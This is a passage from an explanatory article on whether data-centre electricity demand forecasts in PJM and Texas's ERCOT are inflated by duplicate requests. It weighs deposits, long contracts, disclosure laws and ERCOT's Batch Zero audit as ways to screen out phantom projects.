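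In November, consumer advocates from several states and the market monitor asked PJM to delay its December auction until it had removed data centres from the forecast. They warned of billions of dollars in unnecessary costs and a threat to reliability, according to *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction* (Howland, 2026). Removing data centres from the forecast would be a much broader correction than removing duplicates, since some of those data centres will certainly open.

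### How much growth is real

Utilities reply that the demand is real and that the greater danger is building too little. PPL, which delivers power to 1.5 million customers in Pennsylvania, expects data centres to more than triple its peak demand by 2030. Chief executive Vincent Sorgi told analysts that the "near-term risk of overbuilding generation simply does not exist". PPL says it counts only projects with signed contracts, often with financial commitments of tens of millions of dollars. In Texas, the utility CenterPoint expects its load to grow by 50 percent by the end of 2029 (Walton, 2026, *CenterPoint says 14 GW likely eligible for Texas’ ‘Batch Zero’ large-load interconnection*).

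Outside estimates also support substantial growth. The Department of Energy's estimate of 15 gigawatts is only a quarter of what the utilities requested, but that much new demand would still add about 9 percent to PJM's peak. In Texas, demand could still double by 2032, according to Cobler (2026), in *ERCOT*, close to the rough estimate from Batch Zero's base load. Demand is therefore growing quickly, but much more slowly than the requests imply.

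Consumer advocates worry that customers may have to pay for unused lines and power stations. Grid operators worry more about blackouts, which usually cost far more than spare capacity. That is a good reason to keep a larger reserve, but operators still need a forecast that isn't inflated to know how large the reserve is.

### Deposits and long contracts

A deposit makes each additional request more expensive. In Texas, a project that ERCOT moves from base load to studied load must raise its financial security to $50,000 per megawatt (Vegas, 2026, *ERCOT Update*). For a 300-megawatt data centre, that is $15 million. This is a large sum for a speculator with no backers, but less than 0.2 percent of the $9 billion needed to build the data centre, assuming a cost of $30 billion per gigawatt.

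The cost of delay better indicates whether such a deposit would stop developers from hedging with a second request. Patel (2026), in *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load*, reports a warning from the research firm BNEF that the Texas audit could delay 49.8 gigawatts of data-centre load and cost the projects up to $15 billion. If that total covers all 49.8 gigawatts, a delay costs up to about $300,000 per megawatt, six times the deposit. At that cost, a second request would be worth making if it had more than a one-in-six chance of avoiding the delay, even if the developer lost the whole deposit.

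Long contracts can put more of a developer's money at risk. In November, the staff of the Texas commission proposed a standard contract under which a large customer would pay for its own connection, make nonrefundable contributions toward transmission equipment, and owe a minimum bill based on the peak demand in its contract. If the developer in the invented example signed three such contracts, it might have to pay for two unused $60 million lines, so it would probably sign only one. But a contract protects the forecast only if the utility leaves the project out of it until the developer has signed.

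PJM's revised plan for its special purchase could also make utilities forecast more carefully. It would divide the cost according to how much each area's large loads are forecast to grow from the actual summer 2026 peak to 2028/29, so a utility with an inflated forecast would be charged more. But the incentive would be weak if the utility could pass the whole charge on to its customers.

### Disclosure and verification

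A Texas law passed in 2025 requires data-centre developers to disclose whether they have requested electricity elsewhere in the state, so planners can match duplicate requests and count the project once. The law wouldn't reveal a second request in Ohio, and PJM, the grid operator that covers Ohio, could likewise miss a request in Texas. In September 2025, David Rosner, a member of the federal energy regulator FERC, asked grid operators across the country how they decide whether a project is viable, but a national register of requests would do more to expose duplicates.

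ERCOT also requires developers in Batch Zero to support their claims with evidence such as land agreements, equipment orders, construction contracts and agreements with the companies that will use the data centre. ERCOT will remove a project if the developer made a materially false statement or doesn't reply in time, according to Mondaq's *Texas Large Load Interconnection Update*. A developer with two sites could buy or lease land at both, but would find it harder to show a separate tenant for each. The developer could also use one equipment order to support two applications unless ERCOT compared them.

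Batch Zero has shortened the list. By late July, ERCOT had set aside 315 projects because they had no qualifying study. It dropped another 47, with requests for 20 gigawatts, because their developers hadn't supplied a computer model of how the site would respond to disturbances on the grid. These figures are good evidence that the process removes unprepared projects but weak evidence that it removes duplicates, since a developer serious about two sites could complete the paperwork for both, and a genuine project could miss the deadline.

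The audit may provide better evidence. By 3 December, 95 percent of the projects had answered its questions about energy, water and ownership, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026). ERCOT planned to finish the audit by 10 December and present its findings a week later. Outsiders will be able to check little of it, because only six projects had said they were open to publishing their answers. Even a successful audit can't show whether the remaining projects will be built. Batch Zero allocates power for 2028 to 2032, so the first test of that is at least a year away.

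The checks are delaying genuine projects as well as doubtful ones. State environmental permits resumed in November, but by the end of that month there was no public sign that ERCOT had lifted its pause on grid connections. Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa has promised a moratorium on data centres, which would keep phantom projects out of the forecast but also stop real ones.
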